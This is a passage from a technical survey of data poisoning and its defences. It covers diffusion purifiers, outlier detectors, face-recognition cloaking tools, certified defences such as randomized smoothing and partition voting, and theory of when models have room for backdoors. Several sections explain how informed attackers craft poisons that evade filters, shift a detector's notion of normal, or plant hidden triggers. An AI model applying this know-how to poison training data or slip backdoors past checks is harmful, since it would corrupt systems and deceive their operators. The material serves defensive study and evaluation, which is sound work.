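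Du, Hill and Cai (2026) did the calculation exactly in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their program saves the picture after each step and later recalculates the steps one at a time, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Because purification is random, they also purified each attacked picture 50 separate times to judge it. DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. In the new test, its accuracy was 93.33% on clean pictures and 42.75% on attacked ones. A second diffusion purifier reached 35.29% on attacked pictures, and an energy-based purifier reached 6.08%.

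The energy-based result is also a reason for caution about poisoning. In Bhat and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments, an energy-based purifier run on the training data stopped nearly all attempts to use the Narcissus backdoor. A filter of this general type can stop a poison that was not designed to evade it and still fail almost completely against an informed attack at test time. These two results don't show how well it would work against an informed poisoner.

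A filter can appear strong because the attack used to test it was weak. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used little computation against a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%, higher than without the attack, so it had found no useful changes. A second attack succeeded against a weaker purifier with only nine steps. It started from 64 pictures and took two days on two A100s, powerful processors for AI work, or about an hour and a half of processor time per picture. At that rate, one processor would need 750 hours to make 500 poisons and about eight and a half years to poison a full set of 50,000 photographs. These figures are rough, since a poisoner must also predict how training will go and may find faster methods. Still, they suggest that designing a poison to get past a diffusion purifier is more practical for a targeted poison than for an availability poison.

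An attacker can plan for a fixed transformation much more easily. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a picture, so the attacker can calculate most of the harmful change as if the filter weren't there. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that this shortcut works well against such filters but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean pictures.

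Some of the remaining strength of diffusion purifiers comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew the random choices in advance and concluded that the purifiers evade attacks mostly through randomness and have little ability to remove the perturbation itself. In training, the company draws its random noise after the poisoner has posted the photographs, so the poisoner can't know it. But the poisoner can look for a pattern that survives purification on average. A network that trains on thousands of purified photographs may then learn the pattern even if many of the copies have lost it.

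### How grouped poisons pass a detector

Koh and colleagues tested five detectors, one at a time, on training data containing the same poisons. The attacker added poisoned examples equal in number to 3% of the clean ones. The defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

| Detector | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Examples far from the average of their class |
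| Slab | Examples far from their class average, measured along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Singular value decomposition | Examples that lie outside the main directions in which the data vary |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Poisons placed close together pass the nearest-neighbour detector, even if the group is far from every clean example. Grouping also helps against two of the other detectors. Fitting one member of a group means fitting them all, which reduces the training loss more than fitting a single odd example would, so the trained model is more likely to give the poisons a low loss. A large enough group can also create one of the main directions in the data. Discarding exact duplicates wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little random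 noise to each copy.

Putting all the poisons in a few places need not weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues prove this for two common kinds of linear classifier, support vector machines and logistic regression, when there are two classes. If scattered poisons can produce a certain classifier, the same number or fewer can produce it from just two locations, one for each class. The proof assumes that the region the detector accepts stays fixed and is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents.

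The centroid and slab detectors are harder to fool by grouping poisons together, because a few poisons barely move a class average. The attacker instead has to find the most damaging positions inside the accepted region. The resulting damage varied by dataset. Error rose sharply for spam and film reviews, from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, and from 7.5% to 13.7% on the ten handwritten digits. The poisons made no appreciable difference when the task was only to tell 1s from 7s. Koh and colleagues suspect that data with many features and poorly separated classes are easier to attack, but they leave the question open.

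Testing poisons against these detectors takes little computing time. On the spam data, the fastest of the three attacks needed 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the error to 17%, while the slowest needed almost five hours.

Secrecy helped the defender somewhat. When the researchers changed the training method without the attacker's knowledge, the loss detector greatly reduced the damage, but the other detectors were no more effective. Using a larger number of neighbours might also help. The spam attack used about 124 poisons, so the 200th neighbour of any poison would lie outside the group of poisons, and a detector could measure the distance to that neighbour instead. This change might not be enough by itself, because the attack would still have to stay close enough to the class average to pass the centroid detector.

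The poisons were lists of word counts or image features rather than real messages and photographs. A person might well notice a message with an impossible mixture of words. The researchers also ask whether the same attacks would work on neural networks, which remains an open question.

### Does the company gain by moving second?

Training data could be easier to defend than test-time inputs, because the attacker has to post the poisons before the company decides how to filter them. At test time, the company chooses a filter first and the attacker responds to it.

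Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, examined this argument using Fawkes and LowKey. People use these free tools to add faint perturbations to their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition systems built from those photographs fail to recognise them in other photographs. As with other unlearnable data, the "defender" is the company that scrapes the photographs.

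The researchers used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person perturbed all of their posted photographs, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 people. With an ordinary recognition model, the system failed on 55% to 77% of new, unaltered photographs of the protected people, compared with 8% for everyone else.

A company that knows the tool can respond at once. The researchers ran the tools on public photographs and trained a model to produce similar features for the original and perturbed versions of each face. The protected people were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. Such training is easier than adversarial training because the perturbations are already fixed and can't be adapted to the new model.

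The researchers also trained a detector on photographs of 25 people, with and without the perturbations, and tested it on photographs of 20 other people. It found 99.8% of the perturbed photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were perturbed. The detector worked very well on faint perturbations in training data, but it had learned from examples made with the same tool.

A company that knows nothing about the tool can wait for better models. The original version of Fawkes worked only against the model it was designed to fool. Version 1.0 fooled its new target every time but failed against MagFace and a version of CLIP adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not CLIP. Updating the tool didn't help people who had already posted photographs. When half of a person's photographs had the old perturbation and half had the new one, the model that version 1.0 had always fooled had an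 error rate of only 6%.

The release dates make these results weaker evidence about the future than they first appear. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results show that poisons fail against models their designers didn't plan for, whether or not those models are newer. In a separate experiment that gives better evidence about the effect of time, adversarial examples made with four networks from around 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

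These tests mostly changed the recognition model rather than adding a filter, but the same reasoning applies to filters. The company can run a better filter whenever one appears and train again, but only if it has kept the unfiltered photographs.

### When moving second doesn't help

If a company always uses the same public filter, an attacker can run that filter on the poisons before posting them. Cai and colleagues' availability poison, FUSE, resisted low-pass filtering of the training photographs only when the researchers had designed it to allow for missing frequencies.

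Researchers have also attacked diffusion purifiers. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* concerns protecting photographs from being used to fine-tune an image generator, for example to make fake pictures of a person. An initial attack on the diffusion model failed because the altered and clean photographs looked much alike after purification. The researchers then tried another way of making perturbations that would survive. So even an attacker who knows the purifier needs more than a standard attack to find such a perturbation.

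The quick responses in the face-recognition study also required access to the attack. Fawkes and LowKey are public because ordinary people need to use them, but a criminal has no reason to publish a poisoning program. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that even a public tool might be hard to imitate if it made secret random choices for each person. They knew of no tool that did this, and such a tool wouldn't protect anyone from a company that waits for better models.

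Waiting suits face recognition because faces change slowly. A system that learned a person's face at 20 can still recognise them at 30, so old photographs remain useful. A company could even use only photographs posted before the first protection tools appeared. A spam filter, however, needs recent messages, which may contain poisons that no existing input filter can remove.

The company must also notice when its filter fails. An availability poison lowers accuracy on a trusted test set, but a model with a backdoor does well on the same test, so the company has no sign of the failure. The attacker can check whether the backdoor works by submitting a photograph with the trigger and, if it doesn't, can post different poisons before the company next collects data.

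A backdoor attacker also acts after training, and can adjust the trigger at test time to get past a filter. A company that filters only the inputs to a backdoored model is in the same weak position as one defending against adversarial examples. Li and colleagues found that a brighter version of the trigger used in training worked as well as the original, so an attacker facing a filter that fades the trigger could start with a brighter one.

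### ECLIPSE's test against an informed poisoner

Wang and colleagues tested ECLIPSE, their combination of a small diffusion purifier, greyscale conversion and added noise, against an availability poison they designed for the test. They assumed the attacker knew the structure of the diffusion model and the operations that follow it. They crafted the poison by turning the diffusion model's network into a classifier and looking for perturbations that made images easy for it to classify, even after random greyscale conversion and noise.

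The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs for two network designs. All the defences except adversarial training filter the training photographs.

| Defence | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.93% | 24.02% |
| Greyscale | 34.42% | 41.60% |
| Diffusion purifier alone | 67.95% | 65.22% |
| JPEG compression | 80.98% | 78.46% |
| Adversarial training | 82.76% | 80.58% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.62% | 80.11% |

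The researchers conclude that ECLIPSE is robust to adaptive attacks. The result is encouraging, but the attack was probably weak. According to their formula, the attacker simulates the greyscale and noise operations but omits the main part of the defence, in which the purifier adds noise and gradually reconstructs the photograph. The attacker uses the diffusion network's design but doesn't test whether the poison survives purification.

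The other rows support this doubt. JPEG compression and adversarial training gave almost the same accuracy as ECLIPSE, but a poison that exploited a weakness in ECLIPSE should harm it more than defences the attacker hadn't considered. With a ResNet-18, ECLIPSE's average accuracy was only about one point higher on eight poisons that weren't designed for it than on this one. Crafting the poison through the complete purifier, as Du and colleagues did for adversarial examples, would be a better test, though it would take much more computation.

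Many other favourable results come from tests without an informed attacker. In their main experiments on poisoned photographs, Hong and colleagues, Bhat and colleagues, and Dolatabadi and colleagues all used attacks that were older than their purifiers. Peri and colleagues tested their neighbour-based detector on two existing attacks. These studies show fairly well how the filters handle existing poisons, but a new poison designed to get past one of the filters might do much better.

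In some tests, poisons designed to get past a particular defence have been much harder to stop than ordinary ones. Borgnia and colleagues' four-way mixup stopped nearly all the targeted poisons that were designed without considering it, but fewer than half of those designed to counter it.

### Poisoning the filter itself

Many filters learn what normal data look like from the data they receive. An attacker can then use poisons to change the filter as well as the model. The centroid detector gives the simplest example. Suppose it accepts any example within a distance $r$ of the class average, and the attacker places every poison at the edge of that region, always on the same side. With $p$ poisoned and $c$ clean examples in the class, the average moves by at most

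$$d=\frac{p}{c}\,r$$

if the detector keeps all the clean examples. With 3 poisons for every 100 clean examples, the average moves by only 3% of $r$. With 30 for every 100, it moves by 30% of $r$, and the detector accepts examples well outside the original region.

Koh and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. At 3% poison, accounting for how the poisons change the detectors added only a few percentage points to the error on the spam data. At 30% poison, on the task of telling 1s from 7s, an attack that ignored the change in the detectors increased the error by 1.1 points, and one that exploited it increased the error by 7.5 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the slab detector, which measures along the line between the two class averages. Enough poison can rotate that line. A more specialised attack from 2017, also with 30% poison, increased the error by 39 points. An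 attacker is less likely to control that much of a scraped dataset, but one customer could supply a large share of the data for a small service.

A detector that updates itself continuously gives the attacker more chances to mislead it, and the faster it adapts, the easier this becomes. Suppose the detector keeps a running average of all the inputs it has accepted, 1,000 so far. If all the new inputs are poisons at the edge of the accepted region, the attacker needs about 6,400 of them to move the average by $2r$, because each new input counts for less than the one before. If the detector instead gives every new input a fixed weight of one thousandth, so that it can follow real changes in the data, the attacker needs only 2,000.

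Clean inputs pull the average back. As long as they keep arriving and the detector keeps accepting them, the formula above limits how far an attacker can move the average in the long run. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov, who analysed detectors of this kind on web traffic, found that an attacker who controls all the incoming data can shift the detector effectively, but that limiting the attacker's share of the data strictly limits the gain. The limit no longer holds once the detector has moved so far that it rejects clean inputs, because they then stop pulling it back. Dual filtering runs this risk when it retrains, because it learns only from images that its own filters have accepted.

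The company can avoid this by fitting the detector once to trusted data and not refitting it. The attacker may then try to get clean-label poisons into the trusted data. Purifiers also learn from data, and Zhou and colleagues' purifier failed to remove a patch trigger that was in its own training pictures.

An attacker could also use poisons to shift what counts as normal, so that the detector discards the clean examples most useful for training the model. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility but don't use it in their attacks, so an attacker who used it might do more damage than their figures show.

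## What can be proved about filtering poisoned data?

Testing a filter against an informed attacker can show that it fails, but cannot prove that it will withstand the next attack. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. Its usefulness depends on how large that limit is and what the defender has to assume.

### Smoothing for a single picture

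The certificate for purified training data comes from one for adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ that copes well with noise. To classify a picture $x$, the defender makes many copies, adds independent random noise to each, and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big]$$

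Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning class to a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, no change to $x$ with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The function $\Phi$ belongs to the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a random draw from that curve falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of draws fall. It equals 0 for $p=0.5$, about 1.28 for $p=0.9$ and about 3.09 for $p=0.999$. According to *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), this version of the formula is slightly loose, because it treats all the other classes as a single rival with probability $1-p$.

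The formula follows from the worst case. The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud around it, and an attacker who changes the picture moves the centre of the cloud. The change does the most damage when the boundary between the winning class and a rival is flat and at right angles to the movement. A change of length $r$ then lowers the winning probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is below $R$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.999$, a change of length 0.5 cannot lower the probability below about 0.86.

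On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against any change with a length below 0.5. This guarantee is useful for one picture, but if an attacker changes a single value, it covers a change of only about 127 of the 255 brightness steps.

### Smoothing for a whole training set

A clean-label poisoner leaves $x$ alone and alters the training photographs, so Hong and colleagues add the noise there instead. They treat the whole training set as a single input. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, this is a list of 153.6 million numbers. Their procedure for classifying $x$ has five steps:

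1. Add fresh random noise to every training photograph.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model.
3. Train a network on the result.
4. Record the class that the network gives to $x$.
5. Repeat the whole process, for example more than 1,000 times, and take the most common class.

Now $p$ is the probability that a newly trained network gives the winning class, and $R$ limits the total change to the training set. Everything after the first step counts as part of $f$, so the proof doesn't depend on how the purifier works or how the network learns. The purifier helps only by raising $p$. It makes the training pictures clearer, so the networks give the same class more often.

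The defender can only estimate $p$. Hong and colleagues use one batch of networks to choose the winning class and another to calculate a cautious lower limit for $p$, and the system gives no answer if that limit isn't above one half. To establish $p=0.999$ with 99.9% confidence, about 6,900 networks would all have to agree. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 networks at 15 seconds each on an A100 processor, which takes about 1.7 days. Their accuracy on clean data ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the amount of noise.

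### The certificate compared with a real attack

In the experiments on purified training data, attackers altered up to 500 photographs by up to 16 brightness steps per value. The table compares such an attack with the certified radius for $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.999$. The table's figures are calculated from the paper's settings and formula, and Hong and colleagues do not report them.

| Quantity | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | Pixel values from −1 to 1 |
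|---|---|---|
| Certified radius $R$ | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| One photograph, every value changed by 16 steps | 3.48 | 6.96 |
| 500 such photographs, combined $\ell_2$ length | 78 | 156 |
| 500 such photographs, sum of their separate lengths | 1,739 | 3,478 |

The table has two columns because the paper uses two scales. Hong and colleagues convert the attackers' budgets into $\ell_2$ lengths on a scale from 0 to 1, but their formula for adding noise applies to pictures with values from −1 to 1. They don't specify which scale $\sigma$ uses in the certificate.

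Hong and colleagues define the distance between training sets as the sum of the lengths of the changes to each photograph, while the smoothing theorem uses the $\ell_2$ length of all the changes taken together. The sum is never smaller than the $\ell_2$ length, so $R$ is a valid limit for both.

On any of these measures, the attack is at least 100 times larger than the certificate covers. The radius doesn't cover even one photograph changed by the full budget. If the attacker spread the change evenly over 500 photographs, the certificate would cover about 0.16 of a brightness step per value, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Hong and colleagues say their guarantee covers an $\ell_\infty$ change of 2. If that means 2 brightness steps, a radius of 0.77 covers that change in at most three photographs.

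Neither more noise nor more networks solves the problem. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.0 increases the radius to 3.09, which is still too small to cover one photograph, and lowers the networks' accuracy. With $\sigma$ kept at 0.25, the defender would need more than $10^{21{,}000}$ networks, all in agreement, to certify a length of 78.

The certificate therefore can't explain why purification stopped so many of the attacks in the experiments. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a very large gap between what they can certify and what attackers achieve, since clean-label poisoning attacks fail even at sizes where nothing can be certified. The gap is small for adversarial examples, where a practical attack might reduce accuracy to 55% if a defender can certify 50%.

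They suggest that either current attacks are far from the worst possible or a more careful analysis could prove a larger radius, and both may be true. The attacks in their main experiments weren't designed to survive purification. The proof also uses no information about photographs, diffusion models or training, so it has to allow for a learner that responds to 153.6 million values in the most harmful way possible.

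An earlier certificate based on adding noise to the whole training set had the same weakness. Levine and Feizi (2020) write in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that the largest radius reported for it was equivalent to 2 pixels across 13,007 images of handwritten digits.

The certificate also covers only clean-label targeted poisoning. It doesn't cover attacks that alter labels, and Hong and colleagues note that it doesn't hold for clean-label backdoors, because the attacker also alters the picture at test time.

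### Certificates from voting, without a filter

Levine and Feizi's own method assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples, not on how much each one is changed. It needs no filter. The defender divides the training set into $k$ separate groups, trains one network on each, and classifies each new photograph by a vote among the networks.

Levine and Feizi assign each photograph to one of $k$ groups by adding up its pixel values, dividing by $k$ and using the remainder as the group number. The result depends only on that photograph, so an attacker who adds a photograph can't move any others to a different group. Each added or deleted photograph therefore affects one network and can change at most one vote. The method also fixes the order of the examples and the random choices in training, so that a network whose group hasn't changed comes out the same.

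Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The answer can't change if the attacker adds or deletes at most

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1_{c'<c}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

photographs. The classes have numbers, ties go to the lower number, and $\mathbb 1_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The outer brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that 31 of 50 networks classify a photograph as a bird and 12 as a dog. Nine poisons could change the count to 22 against 21, and the answer would still be "bird". A tenth could change it.

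Altering a photograph counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered copy may be assigned to a different group. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four altered photographs.

Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who change only labels. Each network can then learn general features from all the photographs without their labels, and use only the labels in its own group. The table gives results for both versions on CIFAR-10. The number tolerated is the size of the largest attack for which at least half of the test photographs are both correctly classified and certified.

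| Groups | Photographs per group | Clean accuracy | Additions or deletions tolerated | Clean accuracy, label version | Label changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None | 89.02% | 392 |

More groups mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each network has fewer photographs to learn from. With 1,000 groups, the ordinary version classifies fewer than half of the test photographs correctly, so it can't certify half of them against any poisoning. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, and with 3,000 groups of about 20 digits each, the method tolerated 509 additions or deletions at 93.36% accuracy.

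The label version loses much less accuracy, but it relies on the photographs being trustworthy. Its best CIFAR-10 result also covers fewer changed labels than the label-only backdoor FLIP used, which was 1,000, or 2% of the training set.

These certificates hold for any change to a poisoned example, including a bright patch and a false label, and they can also cover backdoors. If the vote on a ship with the trigger is certified for nine changes, removing up to nine poisons from the training set wouldn't alter the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a vote among networks trained on clean data. Without that condition, the certificate might only guarantee that the wrong answer stays the same.

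A company could combine voting with a filter. The proof still holds if the filter processes each photograph separately, as JPEG compression does, because one poison still affects only one group. A filter that compares photographs with one another could break the proof if the company ran it on the whole training set, because one poison might change which clean photographs the filter discards from many groups. Running the filter separately inside each group would avoid this.

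*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the method by dividing the data more finely and using each part to train several networks, which gives larger certificates. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to make accurate predictions, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to $N/n$. If this is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from learners that need less data.

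### How much damage can get past an outlier filter?

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) analyse a single model trained on filtered data. Their bound concerns availability poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to raise the model's average error. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds $\epsilon$ poisoned examples for every clean one. Before training, the defender discards every example outside an accepted region $\mathcal F$.

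For any choice of model parameters $\theta$, they calculate

$$U(\theta)=A(\theta)+\epsilon\,W(\theta)$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on the clean examples, and $W(\theta)$ is its highest loss on any example in $\mathcal F$, the set of examples that the filter would accept. If a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of 2 on the worst accepted example, then with 3% poison $U$ is $0.05+0.03\times2=0.11$.

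This limits the damage because training minimizes total loss. If some model has fairly low loss on both the clean data and the worst poison the filter accepts, training will find a model whose total loss is at least as low. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean examples can't exceed the total. The loss that Steinhardt and colleagues use is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so an average loss of 0.11 means an error rate of at most 11%.

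To find the lowest value of $U$, the algorithm repeatedly picks the worst example that the filter accepts and adjusts the model to handle it. The examples it picks also form an attack. If that attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, the defender knows that the bound is tight.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" (Steinhardt et al., 2017) tests filters that discard examples too far from their class average, using linear classifiers. It first assumes that the filter knows the true averages, which no real defender does. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the attacks tried never raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%.

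The filter gave much less protection on film reviews, where 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, and the two class averages were close together. An attacker therefore had many ways to build a harmful example that the filter would accept.

A real filter has to estimate the averages from poisoned data. With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that the two image tasks were safe. With 30% poison, their attack shifted the averages and raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish.

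The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The training set must be large enough for losses on training and test data to be similar, and the clean examples that the filter discards must not matter much. The loss must also be convex, so that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, and an attacker might steer their training towards a poor solution. Calculating the bound also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters on known datasets, not to guarantee the safety of a system trained on scraped data.

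Koh and colleagues later broke several outlier filters. They left open whether their stronger attacks could help tighten these bounds and whether the method could cover other detectors, such as those based on loss.

Like Tao and colleagues' bound for adversarial training, this one limits an average, so it doesn't cover targeted poisons or backdoors.

### When a model has room for a backdoor

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum ask when a learner can fit ordinary data perfectly and still learn a hidden rule, or backdoor. In their model, the attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger and labels them as the other class.

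A simple example uses inputs of three numbers. In ordinary data, the first number lies between −5 and 5, the second can be anything, and the third is always 0. An input is positive if its first number is above 0 and negative otherwise. The attacker takes some negative inputs, sets the third number to 1 and labels them positive. A linear classifier can fit all of this with the rule

$$x_1+10\,x_3>0$$

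For ordinary inputs, $x_3$ is 0 and the rule gives the right answer, so a test on clean data can't reveal the backdoor. For inputs with the trigger, the left side is at least 5, so the rule always outputs "positive".

A filter that resets the third number to 0 would remove the trigger, with the same effects as erasing the yellow square from a photograph. But the attacker doesn't need to know which number is unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a randomly chosen direction will usually work as a trigger when inputs have many more dimensions than the data occupy and the two classes are far enough apart.

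They use memorisation capacity to measure how much room a family of classifiers has for such rules. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that the family can memorise. The family can memorise the sets if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in the family gives those labels and still classifies ordinary data correctly. For linear classifiers with $d$ input dimensions and data that occupy only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d-s$.

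In this framework, a backdoor is possible if and only if the family can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs. If it can memorise $k$ such sets, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. In the example above, the capacity comes from the unused third number. If ordinary inputs filled a region in every direction, any change to the linear rule would misclassify some of them, so a backdoor would be impossible.

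The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the family and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues found something similar when they poisoned language models, although this theorem covers much simpler learners.

### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum then compare two tasks. Both use the robust loss, which is the share of examples that a classifier $h$ gets wrong when an attacker may add any trigger from a permitted set $\mathcal F_{\text{adv}}$:

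$$\mathcal L(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal F_{\text{adv}}}\mathbb 1\big[h(\text{patch}(x))\neq y\big]$$

In *robust generalisation*, the learner receives a poisoned training set and must produce a classifier with a low robust loss on new data. In *backdoor filtering*, the defender must select part of the training set so that adversarial training on that part produces such a classifier. A filter can therefore succeed even if it misses some poisoned examples.

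One theorem gives conditions under which training on filtered data leads to a low robust loss on new data, even if up to a third of the training set was poisoned. The filter must keep nearly all the clean examples, and some classifier must have a low robust loss on the examples the filter keeps.

The other theorem shows that a robust learner can be used to build a good filter. For example, a robust classifier would recognise a frog with a yellow square as a frog, which would expose the false label "truck". The theorem holds when up to a sixth of the data is poisoned, and the learner must tolerate twice the actual share of poisoned data. Manoj and Blum attribute this factor of two to a limitation of their analysis.

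The tasks are therefore nearly equivalent, but only under strong assumptions:

- There are two classes, and some classifier in the family labels ordinary data perfectly.
- The defender knows the set of permitted triggers, and none of them changes what an input really is.
- The training set contains enough clean examples for the complexity of the robust loss, which must be finite in a technical sense.
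- The defender can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss. This is efficient for some linear problems but may take too much computation for others.

Under similar assumptions, adversarial training either produces a robust classifier or ends with a high robust loss, which the defender can take as a sign of poisoning. Manoj and Blum's experiment with digits fits this result because the adversarially trained network failed to learn most of the false labels.

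These theorems suggest that filtering and robust learning face much the same difficulty. They don't show that a filter built for adversarial examples solves either task. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, returns to the same framework in a chapter on learning under backdoor attacks.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

These theorems depend heavily on the assumption that the defender knows which triggers the attacker is allowed to use. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without some assumption about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature.

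Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the correct labels. A network trained on these photographs became more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when it contained a hat. But cats do sometimes wear hats in unaltered photographs, so a detector with no other information has no basis for removing the altered ones.

Some triggers work without poisoning. An ordinary ImageNet network can misclassify other objects as a tennis ball when someone adds a tennis ball to the picture. On CIFAR-10, antlers make networks more likely to predict "deer". A filter that removed every training photograph with such a feature would also remove useful examples.

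Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind several kinds of defence.

| Defence | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Poisoned and clean examples have different features | Poisons designed to have similar features |
| Searches for a small or simple trigger | The trigger has a particular size or shape | Natural-looking triggers such as hats |
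| Inverse self-paced learning | Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Some clean-label backdoors |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Common features are enough for good accuracy | Data in which rare examples matter |

A purifier also relies on the trigger looking unnatural. It may remove faint noise, but it can't be expected to remove a realistic hat used as a trigger.

The argument is consistent with Manoj and Blum's theorems. A defender who specifies that hats are permitted triggers, and that a dog in a hat is still a dog, has supplied the missing information. The difficulty is in specifying every possible trigger in advance.

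Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average confidence of a model on examples with feature $\phi$, after training on exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. An effective backdoor should be strong, because a few poisoned examples change the model's behaviour greatly. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a detector would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

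To measure a feature's strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training photograph affects the prediction for every other one. They then searched for a group of photographs that strongly support one another. They proved that the best such group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and the estimates are accurate. Finding the best group takes too much computation, so they used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

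They tested the method on eight backdoors, four with false labels and four with correct ones. The filter usually discarded the 10% of photographs with the highest scores before retraining. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of test photographs with the trigger. After filtering, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, and accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

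Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the new method on six of the eight backdoors. On the other two, the attacker had added a trigger to correctly labelled photographs without any adversarial perturbation. When these photographs made up 10% of the data, inverse self-paced learning left accuracy on triggered photographs at 71%, compared with 85% for the new method. Its assumption is weakest here, because correctly labelled photographs can help a network to classify clean ones.

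The new assumption also failed once. In one attack with 5% poison, even half of the training set contained so many triggers that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The AUROC for identifying the poisoned photographs was only 0.609. Training the networks on random samples of 30% instead of 50% raised it to 0.993. Khaddaj and colleagues could discover and correct the failure because they knew which photographs they had poisoned, but a company checking scraped data wouldn't know that.
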